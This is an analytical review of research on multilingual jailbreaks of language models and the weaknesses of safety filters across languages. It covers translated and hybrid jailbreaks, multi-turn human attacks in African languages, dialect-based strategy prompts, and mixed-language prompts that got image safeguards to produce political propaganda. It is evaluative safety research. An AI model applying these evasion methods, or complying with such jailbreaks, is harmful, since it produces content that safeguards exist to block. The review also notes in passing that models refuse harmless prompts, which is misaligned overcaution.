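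Counting only the questions refused in English can also mislead because models don't always give the same reply twice. Suppose a model answers a borderline umbrella question three times out of ten in every language. Seven times out of ten, the model refuses in English and the question stays in the count. The model then has a 30% chance of answering in Zulu, which is recorded as a bypass even though the language made no difference. A tester can check for this by running the English test a second time and scoring the second run as if it were another language. The resulting bypass rate is due to chance.

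### A statistical model of refusals

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the possible reasons for a failure. They sent MultiJail's prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in 61 configurations, each pairing a model with a setting for how random its replies are. Each configuration received every prompt ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million replies. The repetition matters because, in the team's simulation of data with one underlying factor, that factor explained only 24% of the variation when each prompt ran once but 73% when it ran ten times.

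The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where a pupil's chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the configuration is the pupil, the harmful request is the question, and a safe reply is the correct answer. The formula for the probability that configuration *j* replies safely to request *i* in language *L* is

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

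where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and 2 becomes 88%. Four of the parameters do most of the work:

- θⱼ is the configuration's general tendency to reply safely.
- βᵢ is how hard the request is to refuse in English.
- γL is how much harder the language makes all requests.
- τᵢL is any extra difficulty that one request has in one language.

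The other two are corrections. δⱼL adjusts for a configuration doing better or worse in a particular language than its general score predicts, and αᵢ measures how sharply a request separates safer configurations from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero.

If a configuration has θ = 1 and a request has β = −1, with α = 1 and δ = 0, then θ − β is 2 and the chance of a safe reply in English is 88%. A language with γ = 0.3 lowers it to 85%. If the request also has τ = 2 in that language, the chance falls to 43%. An attack success rate for the language would mix these effects, but the formula separates the small drop due to the language from the large drop due to this particular request in it.

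The replies alone can't determine the split between γ and τ, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ leaves every predicted probability the same. To settle the split, the team chose 40 requests whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other values of τ towards zero unless the data support values further from it. The method for choosing the 40 is a rule of thumb, and in a simulation where half of the requests had a real gap, with gaps distributed like those in the data, 27% of the chosen requests had one.

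When the team held back a fifth of the results from fitting, the formula scored a safe reply above an unsafe one 94% of the time. For a language left out of the fitting entirely, the figure was 87.5%, while simple averages by language did no better than chance. The version without τ did equally well on the new language, because a request's special difficulty in a language can't be estimated without data from that language.

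In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder than the language alone would explain, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. This fits the usual account that safety training reaches low-resource languages least. But 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest failure rate in English.

Those 22 count some models up to four times, at different settings. Counting each model once, the total was six of 16. The 22 included all of xAI's Grok models, along with DeepSeek's and some of Anthropic's Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok versions that don't reason before answering, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. Because of Grok's results, English was the least safe language in the study overall.

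Nobody has established why these models are less safe in English, but failure to understand other languages seems to explain little of the difference. Confused replies count as safe, so Grok would look safer in Bengali if it didn't understand the requests. An automatic check found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of the Grok replies it examined, and correcting for them changed every rate by less than a percentage point. The team also read 300 pairs of replies and found detailed help in English beside a short refusal in the low-resource language, so these models do seem to refuse more outside English.

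MultiJail's prompts were written in English first, and their slang or phrasing may lose force in translation. That should make every model look weaker in English, yet the GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. On XSafety, a second set of prompts with different translations, 22 of 53 configurations were again weakest in English. The researchers take this as evidence that MultiJail didn't cause the pattern. But eight GPT configurations joined this group on XSafety and eight Grok configurations left it, so which models are weakest in English depends partly on the prompts. The researchers also suggest that developers aim for different balances of helpfulness and safety, but this remains a guess until someone examines the models' internals.

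### Translation combined with a jailbreak

The tests described so far mostly used plain requests. Hybrid red-teaming translates jailbreaks instead, which can change how the languages rank. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages, using plain requests and two known jailbreaks. One jailbreak restates the request as a logical formula. The other surrounds it with rules and odd strings of text that earlier researchers had tuned against GPT-4o.

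They conclude that high-resource languages are safer for plain requests and more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Averages over the six models, worked out here from the paper's results on 200 HarmBench requests, support half of the second claim:

| Form of the request | English, Spanish, German, Chinese | Arabic, Turkish, Korean | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| Formula in logic | 52% | 51% | 37% |
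| Tuned text | 62% | 66% | 64% |

The order reverses for the logic jailbreak, but for the tuned text the gap only closes. The paper compares how languages rank within each model, which can give different results from comparing average rates.

The effect of language also differed between models, which the averages don't show. With the tuned text, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe replies 99% of the time in English and 58% in Telugu. Claude Sonnet 4 gave none in English and 47.5% in Swahili, and GPT-4o gave 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. Sonnet 4 probably recognised the trick in English but not in Swahili. Qwen almost never resisted it in English, so its lower rate in Telugu probably reflects its weaker command of that language. Testing these jailbreaks only in English would have missed Sonnet 4's vulnerability, while testing only in low-resource languages would have understated Qwen's. Lemofouet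 and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to both jailbreaks, but its figures don't support that.

Models can appear safer in some languages partly because they write poorly in them. Atil and colleagues report only unsafe replies, not invalid ones. Their HarmBench rates are all multiples of half a percent, so invalid replies seem to stay in the total of 200 and count as not unsafe. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages. The average success rate was 68.89% when models could choose the language of the reply and 82.22% when the researchers required English. The prompts were otherwise the same, so the lower rate was partly due to the models' weaker ability to write harmful answers in the other languages.

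### One model, one benchmark, two very different rates

Two of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B in Bengali on requests from HarmBench. Atil and colleagues found unsafe replies to 54% of them, while the *Translational Note* reported 10.7%. The studies used partly different requests, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap. A third of the *Note*'s requests came with a passage of background context, and most of its unsafe replies were to those, so its rate on the kind of request that Atil and colleagues used would be even lower. The rest of the difference must come from the translations, the judges or the way each team ran the model, and the published results don't show which.

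Of these sources of disagreement, the measure of success is the easiest to see. Studies can drop unclear replies or count them as safe, as in the Hmong results. Refusal rates and harm rates can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts about equally often in all twelve languages in the reasoning-guided translation study, but Atil and colleagues found that its share of unsafe replies rose from 11.5% in English to 44.5% in Bengali. The two studies also used different prompts. Some test sets contain requests that aren't harmful. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rate MultiJail's 315 English prompts, it judged 45 of them harmless or nearly so. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and a model that refuses to answer it is scored as safe.

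Translation errors have a small effect on average but a large effect on some prompts. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found noticeable problems in 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of one request in one language, but six of the 50 most extreme values came from severe mistranslations. A request about stealing a car had become a question about warming one up in Bengali, and only 43% of the replies were judged safe. The judge's scale ran from a clear refusal to step-by-step help with harm and had no score for a harmless answer to a harmless question, which may be why so many of those replies weren't judged safe.

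Even a perfect translation can change what a prompt means to its reader. Native speakers looked at 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as references to the FBI or American social security numbers. *How I Aligned Your Model* adapted requests to local culture as well as translating them. This raised the success rate against one of the Apertus models in every language shown and lowered it against the three other models in most of them. A benchmark of translated English requests can therefore overestimate or underestimate the success rate of requests local users would write.

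As in the PyRIT example, an automatic judge's errors matter most when success rates are low. In the item response study, the judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with one human rater on whether a reply was safe in 93% of cases and with the other in 97%. Outside the Grok family, success rates were between 2.3% and 11.8%, about the same size as the judge's disagreements with people. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Agreement between judges also varies by language. The rate of disagreement across three judges was 16% for replies in Javanese and 9.5% for replies in English.

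*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) treats such judges as unreliable in those languages and instead measures how likely a model is to begin a standard refusal, which misses refusals worded differently. Atil and colleagues had native speakers check 100 replies in each language except Swahili, for which they hadn't found a reliable speaker. The highest figure in the *Translational Note*, 24% for Yoruba requests with added context, comes from six replies that a machine labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker has read. Machine labelling errors could create or erase a gap of a few points between two languages, but they could not have produced the 52-point gap between English and Zulu in 2023, because people assigned those labels.

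## Human conversations carried into four African languages

The translated jailbreaks in the tests so far each fit in one message. People trying to jailbreak a model usually need several, because they read each reply before deciding what to try next. Dylan Marx and Marcel Dunaiski of Stellenbosch University in South Africa used Google Translate to translate a set of such conversations into Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu, then asked native speakers to correct and continue them. The results in their paper, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, can be used to roughly separate the effect of machine translation on the human-written conversations from the effect of what people add.

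### The 537 seeds

The conversations came from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had strengthened against jailbreaks. For each harmful request, a red-teamer had 30 minutes in a chat window to get a full answer. If the attempt only partly worked, a second person started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third person tried. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o accepted it.

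Six automated attacks used the same 240 HarmBench requests. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded and labels each model with the short name of its defence.

| Strengthened model | People | Any of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

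The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different set-up, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing them with the human figure. They also qualify the comparison in the other three rows. The automated attacks had one message each, while the people had as many as they could fit into half an hour, and about 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one. People also cost orders of magnitude more. The comparison shows that a model can resist all the standard automated attacks and still give way to a patient person, but not that people beat machines on equal terms. Some automated attackers now use multi-message conversations too, as the jailbroken models used by Kritz and colleagues did in 2025.

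Scale AI released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, or about five each. It left out many on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it removed all the models' replies. Anyone who reuses the set therefore sees the later prompts without the replies that came before them.

Suppose a model must not discuss umbrellas, and someone gets it to list things that keep people dry. The umbrella is second, so they ask, "How do you fold the second one?" If a tester sends the same messages to another model, which lists a raincoat second and an umbrella third, it will explain how to fold a raincoat. A person writing the messages live would notice and ask about the third one.

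### What the quality threshold kept

Marx and Dunaiski translated the 537 conversations and MultiJail, the set of single harmful requests. To find the good translations, they translated each one back into English and compared the result with the original on three measures, where a higher score means a closer match. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, METEOR also counts synonyms, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings.

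A translation passed if it scored more than one standard deviation above its language's average on all three measures. That left 47 single requests and 55 conversations, about a tenth of the set. The 55 conversations are probably shorter and plainer than the rest, since such text translates best, so they may not represent what the red-teamers wrote.

The threshold also varied by language. An isiXhosa conversation could pass with a BLEU score of about 0.60, below the Afrikaans average of 0.67. "High quality" therefore meant Google Translate's best output in each language, and the best isiXhosa translations could still be worse than average Afrikaans ones.

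The paper covers seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 mini. All of them were old when the paper came out in May 2026.

### Single messages

On the 47 single requests, only DeepSeek gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model gave harmful replies least often in English. A test across all the models found no statistically significant link between language and harmful replies (p = 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold).

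That looks milder than the result of Welo Data's 79-language study. The results differ partly because Welo Data's claim concerns only prompts that a model had already refused in English, and partly because the sample here is small. DeepSeek's 17.4% in isiZulu is about eight requests, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. A five-point gap between English and isiZulu would matter to a developer, but a test with 47 requests per model would usually miss it. The low rates are believable, because the item response study found similar ones for newer models outside the Grok family.

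The improvement since 2023 is probably smaller than the paper suggests. The paper compares its low Kiswahili rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. That figure is close to their average for translated requests combined with a malicious instruction, so it very likely comes from that test and not from translation alone. If so, the paper is comparing its own results for bare requests with an earlier result for a jailbreak.

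### Scripts and people

Marx and Dunaiski ran two experiments with the conversations. In the automated one, a program sent the translated messages in order to each of the seven models, regardless of the replies. Rates in English ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o mini. In both isiXhosa and isiZulu, they ranged from 21.8% to 58.2%.

In the human experiment, a native speaker corrected the machine translation of the first message and sent it to a model. The speaker then continued the conversation towards the same goal, with the first five English messages for reference and a limit of ten messages. Speakers could change their approach in response to the model's replies. They worked with three of the seven models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok) and judged for themselves whether the conversation had become harmful. Each language, including English, had three people,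 except Kiswahili, which had one.

| Language | Automated script | Person in the conversation | Gain in points | Range between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | 15.32 | 79.49 to 93.75% |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | 20.04 | 86.67 to 91.03% |
| Kiswahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | 0.99 | one speaker |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | 12.65 | 29.17 to 78.79% |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | 12.31 | 36.67 to 74.07% |
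| Overall | 59.84% | 75.82% | 15.98 | |

The two overall figures are averaged differently. The automated figure is the plain mean of the five languages. The plain mean of the human column is 72.1%, so the overall 75.82% probably pools all conversations, which would give more weight to languages with more of them. Using plain means for both, people added about 12 points instead of 16.

The paper's totals are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a rise from 59.8% to 75.8%, while the conclusion gives 59.5% to 77.08%. The conclusion also gives gains of 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu, more than twice those in the table. These may come from an earlier calculation that used only the best speaker in each language, whose gains work out at 28.4 and 29.7 points. The appendix's isiXhosa results, for nine conversations on each of three models, work out at exactly the best speaker's 74.07%, so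 they also seem to leave out the other two speakers.

### Was it the translation?

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether a jailbreak succeeds in a low-resource language. Their main evidence is that people did better than the machine translations and that the automated success rate rose with translation quality across languages, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92.

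The English row weakens this conclusion, because the rate rose by 15 points when a person replaced the script even though no translation was involved. That gain must come from the other differences between the two experiments, chiefly that people could react to the replies.

People helped most in Afrikaans, which had the best machine translations, and less in isiZulu and isiXhosa than in English. This suggests that repairing translations was not what mattered most. The order is similar when measured by the percentage reduction in failures, which allows for the different starting points. Failures fell by 65% in Afrikaans, 56% in English, 25% in isiZulu, 23% in isiXhosa and 3% in Kiswahili. Native speakers didn't narrow the gap between English and isiXhosa, which was 27 points with the scripts and 30 points with people.

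The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Coefficients that high would be very unusual for single conversations, which either succeed or fail, so they were probably calculated from averages for each language. With only four translated languages, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of significance. Chat models probably also read and write well in the languages that Google Translate handles well, so the same pattern would appear if the translations were perfect but the models' own isiXhosa was poor.

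The authors' view still has some support. Scripts in isiXhosa and isiZulu drew more unrelated and nonsensical replies, as garbled prompts would. Two of the three isiZulu speakers also did far better than the script, at 79% and about 77% (the second figure is calculated from the average). But the third reached only 29%, 20 points below the script. With results that far apart, the average of the three speakers has a standard error of about 16 points, larger than the gain of 12.65 points. In isiXhosa the standard error is about 11 points and the gain is 12.31. Only the gains in English and Afrikaans clearly exceed the differences between individuals, and translation explains those gains least.

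The human experiment also left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the hardest model to jailbreak, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, the easiest, which could push the results either way. The speakers judged their own conversations, while the researchers labelled the scripted ones. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, reviewers and GPT-4o threw out some of the successes that red-teamers had claimed. Nobody checked the African-language speakers' judgments this way, so some of the human gain may come from generous marking.

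A cleaner test would have a speaker correct every message of the script and change nothing else. Comparing that version with the machine translation would measure the effect of the corrections, and comparing it with a free conversation would measure the effect of letting the speaker adapt.

### Careful translations with nobody adapting them

A study in Mexican Spanish comes close to carrying out half of that test. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) started from 363 scenarios that 26 red-teamers had written in English, each in a text version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated them and a third checked the result, but nobody adapted the prompts to Mexican culture or responded to the models' replies. Nine raters for each language then judged four models' answers, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack.

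The success rate fell from 27.8% in English to 22.6% in Spanish, even though the translations were good and the models handle Spanish well. The rate was about 11% in both languages for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 18.1% to 11.2% for GPT-5 and from 50.5% to 32.0% for the French model Pixtral Large, but rose from 31.2% to 35.6% for Alibaba's Qwen Omni. Role play lost the most effectiveness of any strategy, perhaps because it depends more than the others on how a phrase sounds to a native speaker.

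Ford and colleagues attribute the fall to safety training that concentrated on English. That seems backwards, since a model trained to recognise these tricks only in English should be easier to fool in Spanish. A simpler possibility is that the prompts lost some of their persuasive force in translation. They reject this because prompts with a harmful image became more effective in Spanish, which a general loss of force wouldn't explain. But a harmful image needs no translation, so it could keep its force while the words around it lost theirs. Under either explanation, an accurate translation was not enough to keep the jailbreak as effective as it was in English.

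*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful prompts in seven African languages, including Kiswahili and isiXhosa. In another version, people first replaced Western references with African ones, such as national school exams. Models refused less in the African languages than in English, and least when the prompts had local references, which suggests that people contribute more than correct grammar.

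Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm, however. The researchers labeled replies that missed the point separately, as deflected. GPT-4o refused 79.0% of the time in English and 60.7% in the African languages. Of that drop of about 18 points, 7 became harmful replies and 11 became deflections. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful replies rose from 13.9% in English to 32.6% in the African languages, while Grok 4's fell from 23.1% to 9.0%. Most of these rates are for single messages, and several are well above the 10% that Marx and Dunaiski mostly found. One likely reason is that part of the test set consisted of prompts that people wrote from scratch, from which the researchers dropped those that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

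Poorly written replies may also limit what a human translator can achieve. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models in ten African languages, including isiZulu and Kiswahili, and separately scored the quality of the language in each reply. On a scale of 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 in English and 8.4 in the African languages. The researchers call the result incidental non-assistance, since the model fails to help only because it writes badly. A native speaker can perfect an isiXhosa prompt, but the model still has to write the harmful answer. This would explain why a gap remained between English and isiXhosa in the human experiment.

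If so, the low isiXhosa and isiZulu rates aren't very reassuring, because newer models write these languages much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 for its language in the same test. It also scored high on safety, at 96.7, so better writing doesn't have to bring more harm, but safety then depends on the model's refusals.

### Dialect, culture or strategy

In Marx and Dunaiski's experiment, a person changed the language, cultural references and strategy together. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, separated the three, but used a program to do the adapting. Earlier work had shown that classical Chinese, an old literary form of the language, could help to jailbreak models. Xu added Shanghainese and Cantonese and asked whether the dialect itself made the jailbreaks work.

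The program rewrote each of 50 AdvBench requests using a prepared list of choices, such as the role the model should play, the setting and the style. It tried several combinations and adjusted them based on the target's scores. Xu could switch off the choices about local culture or those about the form of the language, or skip the program and send a translation. The targets were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

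| What the target received | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Request in English | 0 to 2% |
| Request in Mandarin | 2 to 6% |
| Request in a dialect or classical Chinese | 0 to 8% |
| Dialect, with strategies but no cultural setting | 100% |
| Mandarin, with cultural setting | 98 to 100% |
| Dialect, with everything | 100% |
| English, Mandarin or a general Chinese style, with culture-free strategies | 100% |

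A list of strategies raised the success rate from under 8% to nearly 100%, while translation into a dialect contributed almost nothing on its own. A list with no cultural content did just as well and needed 1.2 to 1.5 queries per success, compared with 2.6 to 5.8 for the full dialect version. The choice of dialect did affect the number of queries, since Cantonese took about twice as many as classical Chinese against GPT-4o.

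It is unclear whether the program's trial and error also mattered. The culture-free version usually succeeded on its first or second attempt, which suggests that a well-constructed prompt was enough. Xu began a comparison in which the program sampled from the list without learning from the replies. The program succeeded on all 33 requests tried, but only one of the six planned parts was complete.

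There is some reason to doubt the 100% success rate. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 5. Xu multiplied the rating by 20, added 20 points if the reply passed an automatic keyword check, and counted a score of 80 or more as a success, so a reply rated 3 could pass. Of the 150 successes against GPT-4o with the full method, 146 scored exactly 80. In a sample that both GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored, GPT-4o's rating reached 80 without the keyword points for only about 5% of replies, while Qwen-Max's did so for about 45%. Half of that sample came from the strategy conditions, so by GPT-4o's rating alone, at most about 10% of the replies from those conditions would have counted as successes.

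The difference between the rows is more reliable than the ceiling scores. With the keyword points included, Qwen-Max scored the strategy conditions at 88.8% and the plain translations at 2.0%. Both target models understand Chinese well, so Xu's result doesn't rule out that translation quality matters more in isiXhosa, where a model may not understand the request.

Xu's list of strategies automates some of what the native speakers did by hand, but people had to devise the list. Xu recommends testing any dialect jailbreak in Mandarin too, to avoid attributing the strategy's effect to the dialect. Marx and Dunaiski used English as the equivalent control. Without it, all of the gain from human involvement would have looked like the result of fixing bad translations.

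## Filters built on English reading other languages

A translated jailbreak usually has to get past a filter as well as the model's own refusals. A filter can fail in another language by missing harmful text or by blocking harmless text that it reads badly. Most published tests combine both errors in one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × harmful caught ÷ (2 × harmful caught + harmless blocked + harmful missed)

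Suppose a tester sends 100 forbidden questions about umbrellas and 100 harmless ones about hats, all in Swahili, to three filters meant to block the umbrella questions. The first blocks 50 umbrella questions and no hat questions, so its F1 is 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67. The second blocks 90 umbrella questions and 80 hat questions, and its F1 is 180 ÷ 270, also 0.67. The third blocks everything in Swahili, and its F1 is 200 ÷ 300, again 0.67. If the tester leaves out the hat questions, the third filter's F1 rises to 1.

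### English scores and the rest

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested four open filters on seven sets of prompts in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*. They used Google Translate to translate three of the sets, each with 1,000 to 1,680 English prompts, into eight languages. On Aegis, a set of 1,199 prompts, the filter MD-Judge scored 84.6 out of 100 in English and 35.3 in the other languages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 dropped much less, from 68.8 to 63.7.

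The loss was larger in lower-resource languages. Aegis-Defensive, a version of Llama Guard trained further on data from the same source, scored 85 in English, 83 in Chinese, German and Russian, 78 in Arabic, Korean and Indonesian, and 67 in Bengali and Swahili. Part of the drop came from the filter blocking many harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. On XSafety, a set that contains only harmful prompts, the same filter scored higher in other languages (73.1) than in English (67.6). Yang and colleagues suggest that over-blocking explains this, because it can't lower the score on a set with no harmless prompts.

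*OpenGuardrails* (2025) allows a comparison by language. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in many languages.

| Filter | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Korean | Less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
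| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict setting | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 86.3 | 83.9 |

WildGuard, trained on English data, shows the expected gap between English and other languages most clearly. Its score of 17.3 on Arabic means it caught roughly one toxic prompt in ten, if it raised few false alarms. Llama Guard 3 has almost no language gap, but only because it does badly in English too. Its definition of harm differs from RTP-LX's. When Yang and colleagues replaced its built-in rules with the test set's own, its RTP-LX score rose from 49.4 to 60.2 in English and from 45.3 to 50.2 in other languages. Someone who compared only the gaps would choose Llama Guard 3 over WildGuard even for Chinese, where WildGuard is far better.

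Commercial moderation services also score lower outside English. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested several on MultiJail, a 2023 set of translated harmful requests. OpenAI's service scored 82.6 in English and 66.9 in the other languages, while Google's scored 83.1 and 80.9. The researchers' own filter, also called PolyGuard, scored 93.9 and 86.4. Being tested by its developers gave it some advantage, but its lead was large.

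No filter can be expected to score 100 on such sets, because people disagree about what is harmful. Kumar and colleagues had three people label each of 50 items in each of 16 languages. The labellers' agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the majority verdicts on English texts and their translations agreed at 0.94, so translation rarely changed whether people found a text harmful.

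### What the makers claim to cover

PolyGuard's makers trained and tested it on 17 named languages. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims support for 119 languages and dialects. Of its 1.19 million training examples, 26.6% are in Chinese and 21.9% in English. Eleven other named languages, from Korean at 9.9% to Thai at 2.5%, bring the total to 94.4%. The remaining 5.6%, about 67,000 examples, covers the other 106 languages and dialects. If the Qwen team had spread these evenly, each would have about 630 examples, compared with about 260,000 for English.

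The safety examples were probably spread much less evenly than that. The team used a model to translate its data into 15 additional languages, so many of the 119 may have had no safety examples. The list of 119 most likely reflects the languages that the underlying Qwen3 model can read. *CREST* (2025) openly relies on the same kind of transfer. It groups 100 languages into clusters and trains on one or two widely used languages from each (13 in all), and the filter is expected to work in the rest.

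Filters can work in languages they weren't trained on, but a list of training languages is a poor guide to how well they will do in each language. PolyGuard was trained on Thai but not Ukrainian, yet in tests on toxic text it caught 65% of the Ukrainian examples and only 46% of the Thai ones. Its training on Russian, Polish and Czech, which are related to Ukrainian, may have helped, but the two test sets also differ in content, so the scores aren't directly comparable. DuoGuard, a smaller filter, caught 94% of toxic English text and 0.7% of the Ukrainian.

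These tests measure only how much of the toxic text a filter caught. Aegis-Defensive caught 67% of the Thai examples, more than PolyGuard or Google's service, but a filter that blocks too much in rarer languages is likely to score well on such tests. Buyers who need a filter that works in Thai should also ask for results on harmless Thai text.

### Rules that differ by country

Most of these tests use prompts translated from English. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had models write prompts directly in each of 13 language settings, based on rules taken from 17 official documents such as AI laws and guidelines. The simplest prompts each broke one rule and were paired with a harmless version that differed as little as possible.

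| Filter | Simple violations caught | Harmless twins blocked | Disguised violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 27% | 72% |

The disguised violations read like professional or bureaucratic enquiries with local detail. The smallest Llama Guard blocked harmful and harmless prompts equally often, so it did no better than guessing, though its F1 of 0.48 on the simple prompts looks respectable beside the others.

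Language is only part of the reason for these low scores. A filter that has never learned a country's rule will miss violations of it even in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the only one of the six that received the relevant rule with each prompt, did by far the best. It is also the largest, so the rule may not account for all of its lead. The labels are uncertain too, since native speakers agreed with them 81.6% of the time on average.

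Some recent filters show almost no language effect on ordinary content. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026) tests filters that monitor AI agents, comparing their verdicts on the same cases in different languages. For five small general-purpose models acting as filters, the share of harmful cases caught fell by 0.7 points in high-resource languages, 1.2 in Turkish and 0.9 in Swahili and Amharic, where false positives also rose by 0.9 points. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B showed no change. The shifts may have been small because agents' commands look much the same whatever language the user writes in.

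The filters also differed in ways the averages don't show. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B caught 5.5 points less in the low-resource pair, while two models with about four billion parameters shifted towards blocking. One of those, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, changed its verdict in 11.1% of the Amharic cases, the highest rate in the study. When verdicts change in both directions, the total can stay nearly the same even though many users get a different answer.

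### When the jailbreak itself is in another language

To test filters with hybrid red-teaming, Yang and colleagues wrapped MultiJail's translated requests in a well-known jailbreak text left in English. They then tried a different jailbreak text in the same language as the request. MultiJail has no harmless prompts, so F1 scores on it can be converted into the share of prompts a filter caught, as in the approximate figures below.

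| Filter | Translated request alone | With a jailbreak in English | With a jailbreak in the request's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 23% | 99% | 7% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 72% | 100% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62% | 56% | 51% |

MD-Judge missed most of the translated requests when they arrived alone, but caught nearly all of them when they were attached to an English jailbreak that it recognised. Detection dropped when the jailbreak was in the other language too, which left no familiar text for the filter to recognise. The two jailbreak texts also differed in content, so the language may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a tester who translates the request but leaves the seed jailbreak in English could conclude that a filter handles every language well, when it was only detecting the English.

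Bilingual people also often write prompts that mix languages within a sentence. Kumar and colleagues tested filters on a mixed-language version of MultiJail's requests. Scores fell from 82.8 to 74.2 for OpenAI's service and from 94.1 to 88.6 for PolyGuard, while Llama Guard 3 stayed just below 80.

### Political images in mixed languages

Mixing weakened safeguards far more in a test of image generators reported in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, researchers wrote 240 prompts that placed 36 public figures in politically charged scenes, such as a leader holding an extremist symbol. They sent the prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all used the same OpenAI image model. The safeguards blocked all 240 prompts when they were written entirely in English.

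The researchers replaced the names of people and symbols with descriptions and wrote different parts of the prompt in different languages. When they chose the languages deliberately, up to 86% of the prompts got through on one of the three systems, and 68% and 76% on the others. When they mixed languages at random, fewer than 32% got through on any system.

The gap between 32% and 86% shows how much the choice of languages mattered. The gap between 0% and 86% can't be attributed to language alone, because the wording also changed. Help Net Security gives no result for the descriptions in English alone, which would have separated the two effects. The researchers thought rewording wasn't enough, since filters can often work out what a detailed description means.

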